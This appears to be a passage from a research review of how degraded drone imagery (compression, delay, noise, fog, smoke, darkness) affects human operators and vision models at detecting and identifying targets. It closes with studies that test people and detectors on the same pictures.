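A limited video link can force a choice between sending fewer frames and sending coarser ones. Swartz, Wallace and colleagues, in *UAV Imagery Frame Rate and Resolution Requirements Study*, used imagery from real drone missions and found that reducing either frame rate or resolution hurt performance, but frame rate mattered more for some tasks and resolution for others. Experienced image analysts who rated drone video at bitrates as low as 256 kilobits per second judged that dropping frames did less harm than heavily compressing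 every frame with MPEG-2, a common encoder in the 1990s.

Still images may work better than video for finding stationary targets. *Comparison of relative effectiveness of video with serial visual presentation* describes a test in which people searched forested terrain for military targets. Some of the imagery was moving video, and the rest was a series of stills, each of which stayed on the screen until the drone had reached new ground. People found a higher share of the targets in the stills. Since the ground typically takes about five seconds to cross the screen, one still can replace about 150 frames of video. In an earlier test of the same method for finding people lost in the wilderness, searchers found more of them in stills but also reported more false sightings.

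Delay harms steering and timing more than identification because it does not blur the picture. With a delay of a second or more, operators tend to move the camera a little, wait to see the result and then move it again. Even much shorter delays may be tiring. In *Cognitive and Performance Effects of Latency and Sensitivity in Drone Control* (Singh, 2025), nine drone pilots flew a simulated racing course with delays of 10, 50 and 100 milliseconds while a headset recorded their brain activity. The pilots, especially the novices, showed more signs of mental strain at longer delays. The paper's text and tables give different sizes for this increase, so only its direction is usable. The pilots also had no targets to identify, and their longest delay was a small fraction of the two to three seconds that CSIS reports from Ukraine.

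TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried to reduce the effect of video delay by changing the operator's display. *Augmenting camera images for operators of unmanned aerial vehicles* describes one design, in which a computer on the ground uses a three-dimensional map to draw the surrounding terrain as the camera would see it. The operator can then see where the camera is pointing without waiting for the video. *Human factors issues in UAV platform and sensor control*, which reviews TNO's studies, concludes that careful design partly compensates for slow, late or narrow images without using more radio bandwidth.

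### Look-alike vehicles and misleading noise

Birkmire, Karsh and colleagues (1991), in *Perceptibility of Military Vehicle Silhouettes*, tested how noise affects identification. Thirty-two US soldiers learned the names of eight vehicles from their side-on outlines. Four had wheels and four had tracks, including the Abrams tank and a proposed vehicle that the team called the Concept. Each soldier then viewed 96 slides, which showed each vehicle at 12 levels of random noise, and had to name the vehicle and say where it was.

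On a scale from step 1 (noisiest) to step 12 (clearest), the soldiers on average first noticed a vehicle between steps 3 and 4 and could tell tracks from wheels between steps 5 and 6. They could name wheeled vehicles reliably only from about step 8 and tracked ones from step 10. Over all noise levels, they correctly named 50% of the wheeled vehicles and 34% of the tracked ones. They were about equally good at putting both kinds in the right category, but the tracked vehicles were harder to name because they looked more like one another.

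Soldiers confused the Abrams and the Concept more than any other pair. When the slide showed the Concept, they answered "Concept" 22% of the time and "Abrams" just as often. They confused the two even at the lowest noise levels, but they could name the Humvee, a light military truck with a distinctive outline, from about step 6.

Infrared video produces similar confusions. In a simulated flight with an infrared camera 400 metres from its targets, 12 people had five seconds to recognize each of eight Russian-made vehicles. They were right at least 90% of the time for five of the vehicles, but only 67% of the time for the hardest, an infantry fighting vehicle called the BMP-3. When they got it wrong, they usually took it for one of two armoured personnel carriers. They also mistook a fuel truck for an ammunition truck of the same model. In a related test, people searching for one of these vehicles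 made more errors with infrared than with visible video, and more when the camera's view swept over the ground at 12 metres a second than at 8. Moving the camera from 400 to 520 metres away made no significant difference. All the vehicles stood in the open on a sunny day, which favours the visible camera.

Noise can also create false features in an image. Birkmire and colleagues found 16 slides whose results did not fit the general trend. On 13 of these, a large share of the soldiers gave the same wrong answer because the random specks happened to form a shape found on another vehicle. Viewers will rarely suspect that a feature such as a gun barrel is noise.

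In live video, noise changes with every frame, so specks that resemble a gun barrel soon disappear. If a system sends the operator a single still, the false barrel remains for as long as anyone looks. Adding a second observer is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because both people may see the same false barrel in that still. Two or three stills taken moments apart would help, since the same noise is unlikely to appear in each.

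Asking operators how they recognized a vehicle may not reveal such errors. In a follow-up with 22 of the soldiers, the team recorded their eye movements and then asked them which features had mattered. The soldiers' explanations did not systematically match where they had looked. This result is tentative because the eye tracker could not place each glance on an exact part of the vehicle, but it is a reason not to treat a confident explanation as proof.

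### Searching, expectation and fatigue

Operators often have to find an object before they can identify it. In the largest search test reviewed here, 417 paid online workers saw a sample picture of an object, such as a plane, ship or car, and then had to mark every object of the same type in an aerial image. They found 68% of the objects, and 34% of their marks were wrong. In a second round, 249 people found 72% of the objects, and 27% of their marks were wrong.

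Object size mattered most. A statistical model fitted to the results predicted that people would find over 90% of objects covering an area of at least 100 by 100 pixels, but less than 80% of those smaller than 66 by 66. Clear objects were easier to find than blurred ones, and people could often find a small object if it was sharp. They were also more likely to find objects that were the same colour as the sample. A difference in colour did not make them rate an image as harder, so they may not have realised that it made them miss objects.

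These scores are far below what Johnson's criteria would suggest, but they are best read as a measure of how hurried, untrained people perform. The workers had no special training and typically spent about eight seconds on an image. The instructions also left it unclear whether, for example, a van counted as the same type of object as a car.

When an image contained only one matching object, 57% of the marks in the first round were wrong, probably because people expected to find more objects and kept looking until they thought they had. An operator sent to find a convoy could make the same mistake on a road with one truck.

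A drone's flight path limits how long the operator can search. Flying higher makes targets look smaller, while flying lower makes them leave the screen sooner. Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Determining Human Perceptual Envelope in Fixed Wing UAV Surveillance*, tested three speeds and five altitudes. People did better at lower altitudes and slower speeds, but performance held up across the whole range.

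Some operators must also watch several videos at once. Carretta, Patzek and colleagues (2009) tested people with up to four vehicles in *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles*. They cite a simulated combat task in which pilots became less aware of their situation as their mental workload rose.

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people watching for rare signals miss more of them as time passes, often within the first half hour. Short experiments hardly measure this effect. The soldiers in the noise test spent about seven minutes looking at vehicles, at an average of 4.5 seconds per slide, whereas a drone operator may watch an empty road for hours. Fatigue is a good reason to have software watch the video as well, but it doesn't by itself justify letting the software decide what is a target.

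### How far laboratory scores carry over

When soldiers took identification tests both in a laboratory and outdoors, their scores corresponded well. This supports using such tests to compare cameras or displays, but it gives less support for using laboratory error rates to predict those in combat, because the tests differ from real operations in several ways that affect the score.

The share of an operator's reports that are correct depends partly on how often targets appear. Every slide in the noise test contained a vehicle. Suppose an operator reports 90% of real targets and mistakenly reports 5% of harmless objects. If half the objects are targets, about 95% of the operator's reports are correct. If only one object in a hundred is a target, about 15% are correct, even though the operator is equally skilled.

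The background also affects how large a target must appear for an observer to detect it. Agin and colleagues compared their results with the Army's standard detection curve, which designers used to choose sensors. The curve closely matched their results for groups of ten vehicles, but single vehicles in realistic countryside had to appear larger than it predicted. The curve was probably right for a hot spot that stands out from its surroundings and too optimistic for a single truck among trees.

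Tests may also leave out the weakest observers. Forty-two soldiers started the noise experiment, which began with about ten minutes of teaching on eight outlines. Ten of them then could not name at least 13 out of 24 noise-free outlines, and the team excluded their results. Those who passed averaged 19 out of 24 and had more practice before they were tested with noise.

Recognizing vehicles in thermal images is a different skill, because the viewer must learn which parts of each vehicle get hot and how this changes after the engine stops. The noise test used plain outlines and had no untrained group for comparison, so it does not measure how much thermal training helps. Even after training, the Army's observers in Vollmerhausen and Jacobs's data made errors on about one good image in ten.

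In other ways, laboratory tests underrate people. A participant sees an unfamiliar scene for a few seconds, without a map or radio. A real operator may have watched the same village for a week and know that the white truck delivers water every morning. Experiments that remove this knowledge measure eyesight and attention, but little of the judgement that is the main reason for keeping a person involved.

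Nearly all these tests also measured only whether observers could identify the type of object. The observers chose among five kinds of vehicle or eight names, and none had to decide whose vehicle it was or whether a person beside it was a fighter, a mechanic or a prisoner.

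## Experiments on vision models given poor imagery

Researchers test vision models much as they test people, by showing them degraded images and counting misses and false alarms. Because software does not tire, these tests cover more kinds of degradation and many more images than the human experiments. Most of the degradation is simulated, because researchers rarely have a clear image of the same moment to compare with a real smoky one.

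### Smoke, dust, blur and darkness

In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) added nine kinds of simulated damage to drone photographs of people outdoors. They tested three detectors of different design, Faster R-CNN, RT-DETR and YOLOv11. They set each detector's confidence threshold to the value that worked best on clear images and kept it fixed, because a drone crew cannot retune it during a flight. The table gives the share of people each detector found at the most severe level of damage in SARD, a set of frames in which actors play injured or lost people.

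| Condition | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 88% | 89% | 89% |
| Rain | 78% | 84% | 86% |
| Sun glare on water | 63% | 65% | 67% |
| Motion blur | 40% | 33% | 48% |
| Smoke | 30% | 32% | 39% |
| Dust | 16% | 5% | 6% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The simulated smoke and dust let through similar amounts of light on average, about 25% and 24%, and left almost the same contrast in the image. YOLOv11 found more than six times as many people in smoke as in dust, so contrast alone is a poor guide to how a detector will perform. The dust was brown and grainy while the smoke was grey, but the test does not show which difference mattered.

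Glare mostly added false alarms. Faster R-CNN's false alarms rose from 33 to 655, so about half of its detections were wrong. An operator checking its detections would spend much of the time looking at reflections.

The low-light setting removed about 95% of the light, which corresponds to a dim dusk, and no detector found any of the 1,097 people. Lowering the detection threshold would not have helped, because a measure that covers all thresholds fell almost to zero. At a milder setting that kept a third of the light, Faster R-CNN found 45% of the people in HERIDAL, a set of high-altitude wilderness photographs, while YOLOv11 found 5% and RT-DETR found none. All three received the same pictures, so the pictures still contained usable information, and the misses were partly due to the detectors.

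Vinaykumar and Kamasani also ran YOLOv11 on 300 real drone photographs taken at dusk or night, and it found 2 of the 759 people in them. The photographs showed city scenes with street lighting, unlike the training images, and they ran no daytime comparison, so darkness may explain only part of the failure.

Motion blur affected the two sets of photographs very differently. The detectors found 33 to 48% of people in the blurred SARD frames but at most 0.3% in the HERIDAL ones. The software scaled the blur to the size of the frame, so it was 16 pixels long in SARD and 100 in HERIDAL. People were about the same size in both sets, mostly between 32 and 96 pixels across. A claim that a model tolerates blur therefore means little without the size of the targets in pixels.

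In poor conditions, the detectors typically failed by missing people. When they did find someone, the box usually stayed on the person. An operator who sees a frame without boxes cannot tell whether the ground is empty or the detector has failed. Vinaykumar and Kamasani, both at Flower Mound High School, ran everything on one consumer graphics card and released their code and results, so others can check these figures.

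Even light fog can make a detector much less accurate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested a detector called YOLOv5m on video of small drones filmed from the ground, with ten levels of artificial fog added. The detector was scored by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct, across all confidence thresholds. The score fell from 0.57 in clear air to 0.37 in the lightest fog, 0.19 at the third level and 0.02 at the tenth. A test that compared only clear air with thick fog would have missed that most of the loss came by the third level.

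The team's fog was thickest in the middle of the picture, where most of the drones were. When they spread it evenly, the score fell less, to 0.49 at the lightest level and 0.11 at the heaviest. A small drone against a plain sky also has few distinguishing features besides contrast, so a truck on a road might stay detectable in thicker fog.

### Vision-language models and simulated smoke

Vision-language models often appear more robust than these detectors. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applied 12 kinds of damage, each at five levels, to overhead images. Conventional detectors lost an average of 5 to 8 mAP points from starting scores of 60 to 71. Vision-language models that answered questions about damaged images lost less than two percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest that training on text makes models rely on the overall content of a scene more than on fine detail.

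Some of these scores may be stable only because the model hardly uses the images, which would make it seem robust to any damage. One model, LHRS-Bot, answered 35.72% of questions correctly on undamaged images and exactly the same share under seven of the nine kinds of damage used in that test. It may have drawn its answers largely from the wording of the questions. Yara found something similar in *HorusEye*, where a model called LLaVA scored 64% on a posture test whether its images were in colour or grey, cropped or whole. Yara suspects that LLaVA kept giving the most common answer.

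In some cases, accuracy fell much more than the average. Motion blur, the most harmful type of damage overall in REOBench, cut one conventional model's accuracy at naming the type of scene from 85% to 23%. It cut the accuracy of the vision-language model that did best on undamaged images from 97% to 71%.

HorusEye also tested whether models could draw a box around a person described in words, such as "the man on the left". Yara measured how much each box overlapped the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match.

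| Model | Clear | Fog | Smoke | "Thermal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.21 |

The "thermal" images were ordinary photographs converted to greyscale, so the last column shows how much these models depend on colour and gives little information about thermal cameras. Both models are also older than the best available in late 2026.

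The small losses in smoke should be interpreted even more cautiously. Yara simulated smoke by blending a patchy grey layer into everyday photographs taken in clear air. The layer's thickness did not depend on distance, whereas real smoke hides a far truck more than a near one. The pictures were also stills, so the smoke never drifted or thinned.

Any test that fades a finished photograph also understates camera noise. Suppose a truck differs from the road by 40 brightness levels and the camera's noise is about 4 levels, a ratio of 10 to 1. An artificial layer that lets through 5% shrinks the difference to 2 levels, but it also shrinks the noise to 0.2, so the ratio stays at 10 to 1 apart from rounding. Real smoke dims the light before it reaches the sensor, which then adds its usual noise. The difference is again 2 levels, but the noise is still about 4. A model might find the truck in the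 faded photograph and have almost no chance in real smoke.

Simulations can also be too hard if they contain patterns that real smoke never produces. *HazyDet* (2024) therefore compared its artificial haze with real haze in drone photographs and found it statistically closer to real haze than earlier simulations were. This check is sensible, but two images with similar statistics can still lead a detector to different errors.

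### Why unfamiliar images do the most harm

A network can learn any pattern that helps it label its training images correctly, including fine textures that people barely notice. Noise, haze and compression change those textures first. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) describes models that classify vehicles by image noise instead of by shape. Such a model can fail on an image even when a person can still see a truck's outline clearly.

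A detector can miss more targets even in sharper images if they differ from the images it was trained on. Levy Birkental and colleagues trained their detector on frames shrunk to 640 pixels, then tested it on frames of 1,280 pixels. Despite the extra detail, the share of small drones it found fell from 95% to 92% in clear air and from 62% to 52% in light fog.

Military vehicles are unfamiliar to most publicly available detectors. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of detectors on 3,316 frames recorded at military sites in France and Norway. The frames showed people, civilian cars and armoured vehicles such as the T-72, some partly hidden by trees. Only the project's partners had access to this footage, so no model could have trained on it.

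No model reached 10% for small objects (less than 32 by 32 pixels in area) filmed from the air, on a strict version of average precision that also rewards exact placement of the box around the object. For large objects, the best versions of most models scored between 50 and 59%. Some of the low scores understate the models' accuracy, because the correct box for a tank included the gun barrel and a model that boxed only the hull lost marks. The team had also merged all vehicles into one class, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a model could tell a tank from a van.

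The study shows how a civilian detector performs when developers use it unchanged or retrain it only on civilian drone footage. It does not show how well a model trained on military images could perform. The companies and institutes involved conclude that training on military images is still essential, and note that suitable images are scarce.

Infrared detectors transfer badly between datasets too. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes large differences in sensor, altitude, time of day and weather both between and within infrared drone datasets. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025), one detector found between 70 and 93% of targets in three commonly used datasets but 30% in images of tiny ships taken from space. The change in scene and camera caused this drop without any added smoke or noise.

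### What compression does to a detector

Compression affects an onboard model only indirectly, for example if its training images came from stored video. It matters more for detection software on the ground.

Detectors tolerate moderate compression well. O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems*, encoded 50 surveillance videos at five quality levels with H.264. They scored a YOLOv5 detector by F1, which combines the share of objects found with the share of boxes that are correct. The score was 0.89 at both 2.32 million and 0.34 million bits per second on average, then fell to 0.84 at 0.19 million and 0.76 at 0.12 million. Human observers showed the same pattern in the Army's drone experiments of the 1970s.

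The detector failed first on small objects, and it did worst in dark or unevenly lit scenes and with fast-moving objects. Detection worsened more for bicycles and motorcycles than for cars, probably because compression easily destroys thin shapes. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) likewise found that bicycles became nearly undetectable in low-quality H.265 video, while other objects remained easier to detect. An average score for a video link can therefore hide a failure to detect an entire class of object.

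Common measures of picture quality don't reliably warn of this. Dremin, Kozhemyakov and colleagues (2024) compared nearly 40 such measures with the performance of detectors on compressed images in *Machine vision-aware quality metrics for compressed image and video assessment*, and found correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement. O'Byrne and colleagues had found that one of these measures, VMAF, followed detection fairly well when they averaged over many videos. The two results are compatible, since an average can be informative even when the score of a single image is not. But a drone would need a reliable score for the current image, and a check designed to detect when video is too poor for human viewing may be of little use in predicting how well a detector will perform.

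Spending more bits on the objects that software has already found does not solve the problem either. Xu tested this on drone video by keeping those objects at full resolution and coarsening the background. At 100 kilobits per second, accuracy rose from 66% to 74% on questions about whether something was present, but fell from 60% to 53% on questions about whether nothing had happened. At 10 kilobits per second and below, the method made no clear difference.

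The steepest loss of accuracy was on radar images. In *Task-Based Evaluation of Raw Radar Data Compression*, Chrabot (2026) trained a small network to distinguish three Soviet-designed vehicles: the T-72 tank, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and the BTR-70 armoured personnel carrier. The network correctly identified the vehicle in 89.3% of 300 uncompressed images. Chrabot then compressed the images with H.265, a video encoder. The network's accuracy was 88.3% at a compression ratio of about 18 to 1, but 48.0% at about 46 to 1, where guessing would give 33%.

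The test used radar images, which consist of bright points on a speckled background. H.265 was not designed for such images, so the compression ratio at which accuracy collapses will not carry over to camera video. The effect of improving the network may carry over. Better training added three points on uncompressed images, where an earlier version had scored 86.0%, but almost nothing at the heavier compression, where that version had scored 47.7%.

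Chrabot preregistered the study, which means publishing the rules for judging the results before looking at them. The rules cover object detection in radar data, and the three-vehicle test was a side experiment. One of the two rules limits false alarms. Chrabot added it after the first results existed but, he says, before he had read them. The rule proved useful on a radar image of a port, where compression with JPEG2000, a still-image encoder, preserved 91% of the original detections but also created about one and a half false detections for every original one.

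### What retraining restores

The obvious remedy is to train the model on degraded images. Levy Birkental and colleagues trained a second copy of their detector on equal numbers of clear and foggy images and compared its mAP with the first copy's.

| Fog level | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 1 (lightest) | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
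| 10 (heaviest) | 0.02 | 0.09 |

At the fifth level, the gain from retraining is more than fourfold. Both copies of the model have the same design and receive the same pictures, so most of the loss at that level came from the original training rather than from missing information. Retraining helps little in the heaviest fog, perhaps because the pictures contain little usable information. It also lowered the score in clear air by about 9%, mainly through more false alarms.

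This test favoured retraining, because the same software made the fog for training and testing, at the same ten levels. Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran a harder test. They retrained their three detectors on two milder levels of simulated darkness and tested them on the most severe level, where none had found anyone before retraining. The retrained detectors found between 6% and 19% of the people. On the real night photographs, YOLOv11 found 4 of 759 people after retraining, up from 2.

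Training a network on one kind of image damage doesn't necessarily teach it to cope with another. A network trained on artificially darkened images will come to rely on whatever survives that darkening, such as a certain pattern of noise. Real night scenes have street lamps and deep shadows, and are filmed with a different camera. It is also hard to predict how the training will affect detection under other kinds of damage. After the low-light training, the share of people Faster R-CNN found rose by nearly 4 percentage points on average across the other kinds of damage, while the share RT-DETR found fell by about 4 points.

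To handle compressed video, O'Byrne and colleagues added 22,571 artificially compressed pictures to the training set and gained about one percentage point at the lowest bitrate. Liezenga and colleagues retrained one version of RT-DETR on civilian drone footage. Its score on a more lenient version of average precision rose from 17.5 to 27.1% in military footage filmed from the air, but fell from 26.9 to 18.9% in footage filmed from the ground. A developer who retrains a model for one condition has to test it again in all the others, preferably on real images.

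### The Air Force test and what followed

Misses and false alarms do less harm if the model's confidence score indicates when they are likely. A test that the US Air Force disclosed in 2021 became a standard example of a score that failed to do so. Major General Daniel Simpson, then assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described an experimental target-recognition program. It had performed well with data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above.

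According to the news article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Simpson said that the program was now accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence was 90%. If both figures describe the same answers, a commander who relied on the score would have expected nine out of ten to be correct, but only two or three would have been. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should abandon the work.

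The article does not give the number of images or the type of model. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so we can't tell from this account which change worsened performance. The result is best read as an early warning about changed viewpoints. It is not an error rate for current systems, and the test did not involve smoke, jamming or compression.

Later work suggests that overconfidence depends on the kind of change in the pictures. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compared pictures with visible damage, such as blur or noise, with undamaged pictures of new subtypes, meaning unfamiliar varieties of a class the model already knew. At levels of damage that reduced accuracy as much as the new subtypes did, average confidence fell by 17.3 points for the damaged pictures but only 9.9 for the new subtypes. A sharp picture of an unfamiliar type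 of truck may therefore be more likely to produce a confident mistake than a foggy picture of a familiar one.

The fog experiment fits this pattern. From about the fifth level of fog, the detector trained on clear images made no correct detections with high confidence, so a fixed confidence threshold would have turned most of its uncertain detections into misses. Image damage tends to lower confidence but doesn't always, because random noise can also resemble a feature the model relies on.

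Vision-language models can also state their confidence in words, but the wording is not a reliable guide to accuracy. Yara scored answers by counting invented details and words such as "definitely", then subtracting for hedges such as "might be". Gemini's boxes were less accurate in smoke than in clear images, but its score stayed at 0.44. BLIP-2's score rose from 0.35 to 0.49, which means more invention or more unwarranted certainty. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared the confidence that two small models stated with the probabilities they computed internally, and reports that the probabilities were better at indicating errors on degraded images. A system that passes only the model's sentence to the operator leaves out those probabilities.

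### Correcting the scores and declining to answer

Developers can correct a model's confidence scores after training. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a single number before turning them into probabilities, which lowers or raises all the scores. This can make average confidence match average accuracy, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the model gave both the same score. It did not help the small vision-language models.

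A more flexible method fits a curve that converts each raw score into the share of answers with that score that were correct. Kuzucu and colleagues, whose work Taylor and colleagues review, applied such a curve to detectors on street scenes with artificial fog. The scores became more reliable, but the detectors still located objects less accurately because of the fog. An accurate score of 0.4 is more useful to the operator than an inflated 0.9, but the operator still lacks an identification.

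Calibration can also fail unevenly. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* notes that in new surroundings a detector may be overconfident about one class or size of object and underconfident about another, so no single correction fits both. This is a particular danger for models that adapt in the field by using their own confident predictions as training labels, because they will train on any that are wrong.

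*Abstention* means that the model gives no answer when its score is below a threshold. Suppose a model examines 100 trucks and accepts only labels scored 0.9 or higher. In clear air it might accept 80 labels, of which 76 are right. In fog its scores fall together with its accuracy, so it might accept 10 labels, of which 9 are right. Abstention then prevents most errors but leaves 90 trucks unlabelled. If the trucks are of an unfamiliar type, the scores fall less, and the model might accept 60 labels, of which 35 are right. The threshold therefore screens out errors only when low accuracy comes with low scores. In the Air Force test, abstention would probably have stopped few of the errors.

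Taylor and colleagues used a single threshold for all weather, which missed more objects in fog than intended. They describe a similar problem in a detector that Oksuz and colleagues designed to monitor its own reliability, with thresholds tuned separately for each class. When Oksuz and colleagues moved the detector from one collection of road images to another, most of its errors were missed objects. An operator cannot tell from the screen whether a detector withheld a doubtful object or failed to detect it, unless the software indicates that it has abstained.

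Another safeguard is to detect unfamiliar inputs before relying on the software's answers about them. The software might measure how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images, or it might just flag answers given with low confidence. The experiment with new subtypes shows that a low-confidence alarm will respond more readily to blur, which an operator could notice without help, than to a new kind of vehicle, even when both cause equally many errors.

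A drone can measure some conditions directly instead of inferring them. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that ambient light is one of these, so the drone could warn the operator or switch off a daylight detector at dusk. Smoke is harder to measure because its thickness along the line of sight changes from moment to moment. Any alarm that works will go off most often in the worst conditions, leaving the decision to an operator whose link may also have failed.

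## Direct comparisons of people and vision models

The experiments on people and the experiments on models used different pictures, so comparing their scores cannot show whether people or models are better. In a direct comparison, both are tested on the same pictures and scored by the same rule. Few researchers have done this, and fewer have done it with poor imagery.

### Searching thermal images for missing people

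The comparison closest to a drone operator's work is in *High-resolution thermal infrared dataset for airborne person detection in SAR missions* (Büttner, Führer and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Applied Sciences in Kempten, Germany. The study aimed to improve detectors for mountain rescue, where drones usually carry thermal cameras with 640 by 512 pixels and rescuers check the images by eye. Its test set contains 1,988 thermal images of this size showing 2,643 people, taken from real operations and from exercises with rescue organisations. The people are about ten pixels tall on average. On a hot day the ground can be as warm as a body, so a warm spot alone is weak evidence of a person.

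The team trained five detector designs on several collections of thermal images. The best was a version of YOLOv8 trained on the team's own collection of 9,788 images, taken mostly from cable cars, towers and bridges. It reached a mean average precision of 0.55. No detector trained on the other collections scored above 0.31, so suitable training images made a large difference.

To test human performance, the team randomly divided the test pictures into ten sets of about 200 and gave one set to each of ten people. Five belonged to rescue teams and knew thermal drone images well, while the other five had never searched thermal images for people. Everyone had ten seconds per picture to draw a box wherever they suspected a person.

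All ten people did better than the best detector. Each person's boxes gave two numbers, the share of people found and the share of boxes that were correct. A detector has a curve of such pairs, one for each confidence threshold. Someone who scores above the curve finds more people than the detector does when the same share of their boxes is correct. If people and the detector were equally good, and each person was as likely to score above the curve as below it, the chance of all ten scoring above it would be about 1 in 1,000.

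The rescuers did only slightly better than the beginners. Each group had five people, and everyone saw different pictures, so the test could not measure a small difference. But the result is plausible, since noticing a human shape takes less training than telling one tracked vehicle from another.

The detector needed about 3 milliseconds per picture, so it could search the whole test set in six seconds, while one person allowed ten seconds per picture would need five and a half hours. Each participant worked for only about half an hour, and the team did not measure fatigue. The pictures also contained more than one person on average, whereas in a real search nearly every picture contains no people.

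The scoring may have favoured the people, so their lead may be smaller than it looks. Because the targets were so small, a human's box counted as correct if it overlapped the true one by more than 10%. The detector's score of 0.55 uses the usual 50% threshold, and Büttner and colleagues do not say which threshold they used for its curve. The choice could make a large difference. If a box 10 pixels tall and 8 wide is off by two pixels both vertically and horizontally, the area it shares with the true box is only 43% of the area the two cover together, which is enough to count as correct at the 10% threshold but not at 50%.

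Büttner and colleagues also describe a search for a lost hiker in Japan, reported by Manzini and Murphy in 2023. The searchers ran large numbers of drone photographs through two models, chosen from 19 trained on the main public datasets of colour search-and-rescue images. Both had shown promise in the laboratory, but neither detected people reliably in the mountains. The models labelled tree trunks and rocks as people, and they missed members of the search party who were known to be in the area and whom a person could see in the photographs.

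The search was an unplanned test, but it was not scored because the account gives no count of the people the human viewers missed. It does show that a good laboratory score may be a poor predictor of performance on a new mountainside.

### A claimed advantage at long range

The clearest claim that software outperforms people on poor imagery comes from Zhang and colleagues' experiment with radio towers around Orlando. They concluded that a detector did better than people beyond about 1,100 metres in long-wave infrared, where the humid air had removed most of the contrast.

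The evidence does not fully support the claim, because the 11 people and the detector looked at different pictures. The team had tested the detector in an earlier study on footage from a moving vehicle, where it missed 49 of the 157 towers. Most of the missed towers had trees or power cables in front of or behind them. For the comparison with people, the team kept only towers against a clear sky and averaged the detector's confidence scores over each 250 metres of distance, counting a missed tower as zero. They then plotted these averages as a line over the curve they had fitted to the human results.

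Using confidence scores understates the detector's performance. If it found ten out of ten towers with a confidence of 0.6 each, its line would be at 0.6 even though its hit rate was 100%. Leaving out the cluttered towers favours the detector, because the people had to find towers among buildings, trees and lamp posts. The published results don't show which effect is larger. The comparison also ignores false alarms by both the people and the detector, so a detector that put boxes on every pole would not have been penalised.

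Zhang and colleagues acknowledge some of these limitations. Their detector was trained on only 264 thermal images, and they note that better-established detectors may detect targets at longer distances. They used their own because hardly anyone publishes a detector's performance by distance.

Their explanation is still reasonable. They suggest that software gains most where contrast limits the viewer more than resolution does, because it can respond to differences of a few brightness levels that the eye overlooks. But the observers saw images with one simple contrast adjustment applied to the whole frame. A better adjustment might have let them see farther, so the result supports improving the display as well as using a detector.

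### Camouflaged soldiers

Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025), in *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, asked whether a detector could replace human volunteers in army camouflage tests. The study gave the detector and the volunteers the same pictures, though it was not meant as a contest between them. The researchers, most of them at TNO, pasted a soldier in various suits into photographs of open bushland and of an Amsterdam street. Six people, two of whom co-wrote the study and none of whom had a military background, pressed a key as soon as they found the soldier. They then indicated how far from the soldier they could look and still recognize a person in their peripheral vision.

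The people failed to find the soldier in only 4 of about 1,500 trials, and usually took less than a second. Much the same pictures were hard for them and for the detector, a small, fast one called YOLOv4-tiny. It tended to be less confident about soldiers that people took longer to find (a correlation of −0.65, where −1 or 1 would be perfect) and more confident about those that scored higher on the corner-of-the-eye measure (0.76). In 14 frames from a film of a real soldier walking through a forest, the correlation with the corner-of-the-eye measure fell to 0.58, and the correlation with search time was too weak to distinguish from chance.

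The exceptions are more useful for choosing between an operator and a model. One high-contrast pattern made the detector much less confident, especially about soldiers close to the camera, though people still found them easily. The detector also missed the soldier in the film when he squatted. Van der Burg and colleagues suggest that it needed to see most of a body, while people can recognize someone from a few parts. If that holds for other detectors, a hedge that hides half a truck will hinder the onboard model more than the operator.

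The people had an easy task, because they knew that every picture contained exactly one soldier. The study also left out fog, rain and darkness, and YOLOv4-tiny was already an old model when the study appeared.

### Two older comparisons

In *Comparison of human observer and algorithmic target detection*, Weber (2005) measured how many targets people and an algorithm found at different rates of false alarms. The infrared images showed ground targets in open country, some of them very hard to see. The algorithm found most of the same targets as the people but produced many more false alarms at any useful setting, and its confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. It located targets by combining several measures of contrast, a much cruder method than a modern neural network, so its scores have only historical interest.

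Weber's findings about people are less dated. As in Kempten, experience did not strongly predict performance. Weber also found that a majority vote among several observers significantly reduced false alarms.

By 2017 neural networks could match people on good photographs. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) compared 15 online workers with three networks at naming the breed of dog in photographs of ten breeds. Viewers saw each photograph first with the heaviest blur or noise, then in clearer versions until they named the breed correctly. Without distortion, people were right 93% of the time (leaving out one participant who scored 8%), and the networks did about as well. On distorted photographs people were far more accurate, even compared with networks retrained on the same kind of distortion.

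People and networks also failed in different ways. People lost accuracy faster with blur than with noise, and the networks did the opposite. Without retraining, the networks assigned most of the heavily distorted photographs to the same one or two breeds. People's mistakes correlated little with the networks' mistakes, so combining the two might help, provided that someone can tell which is right about a given picture.

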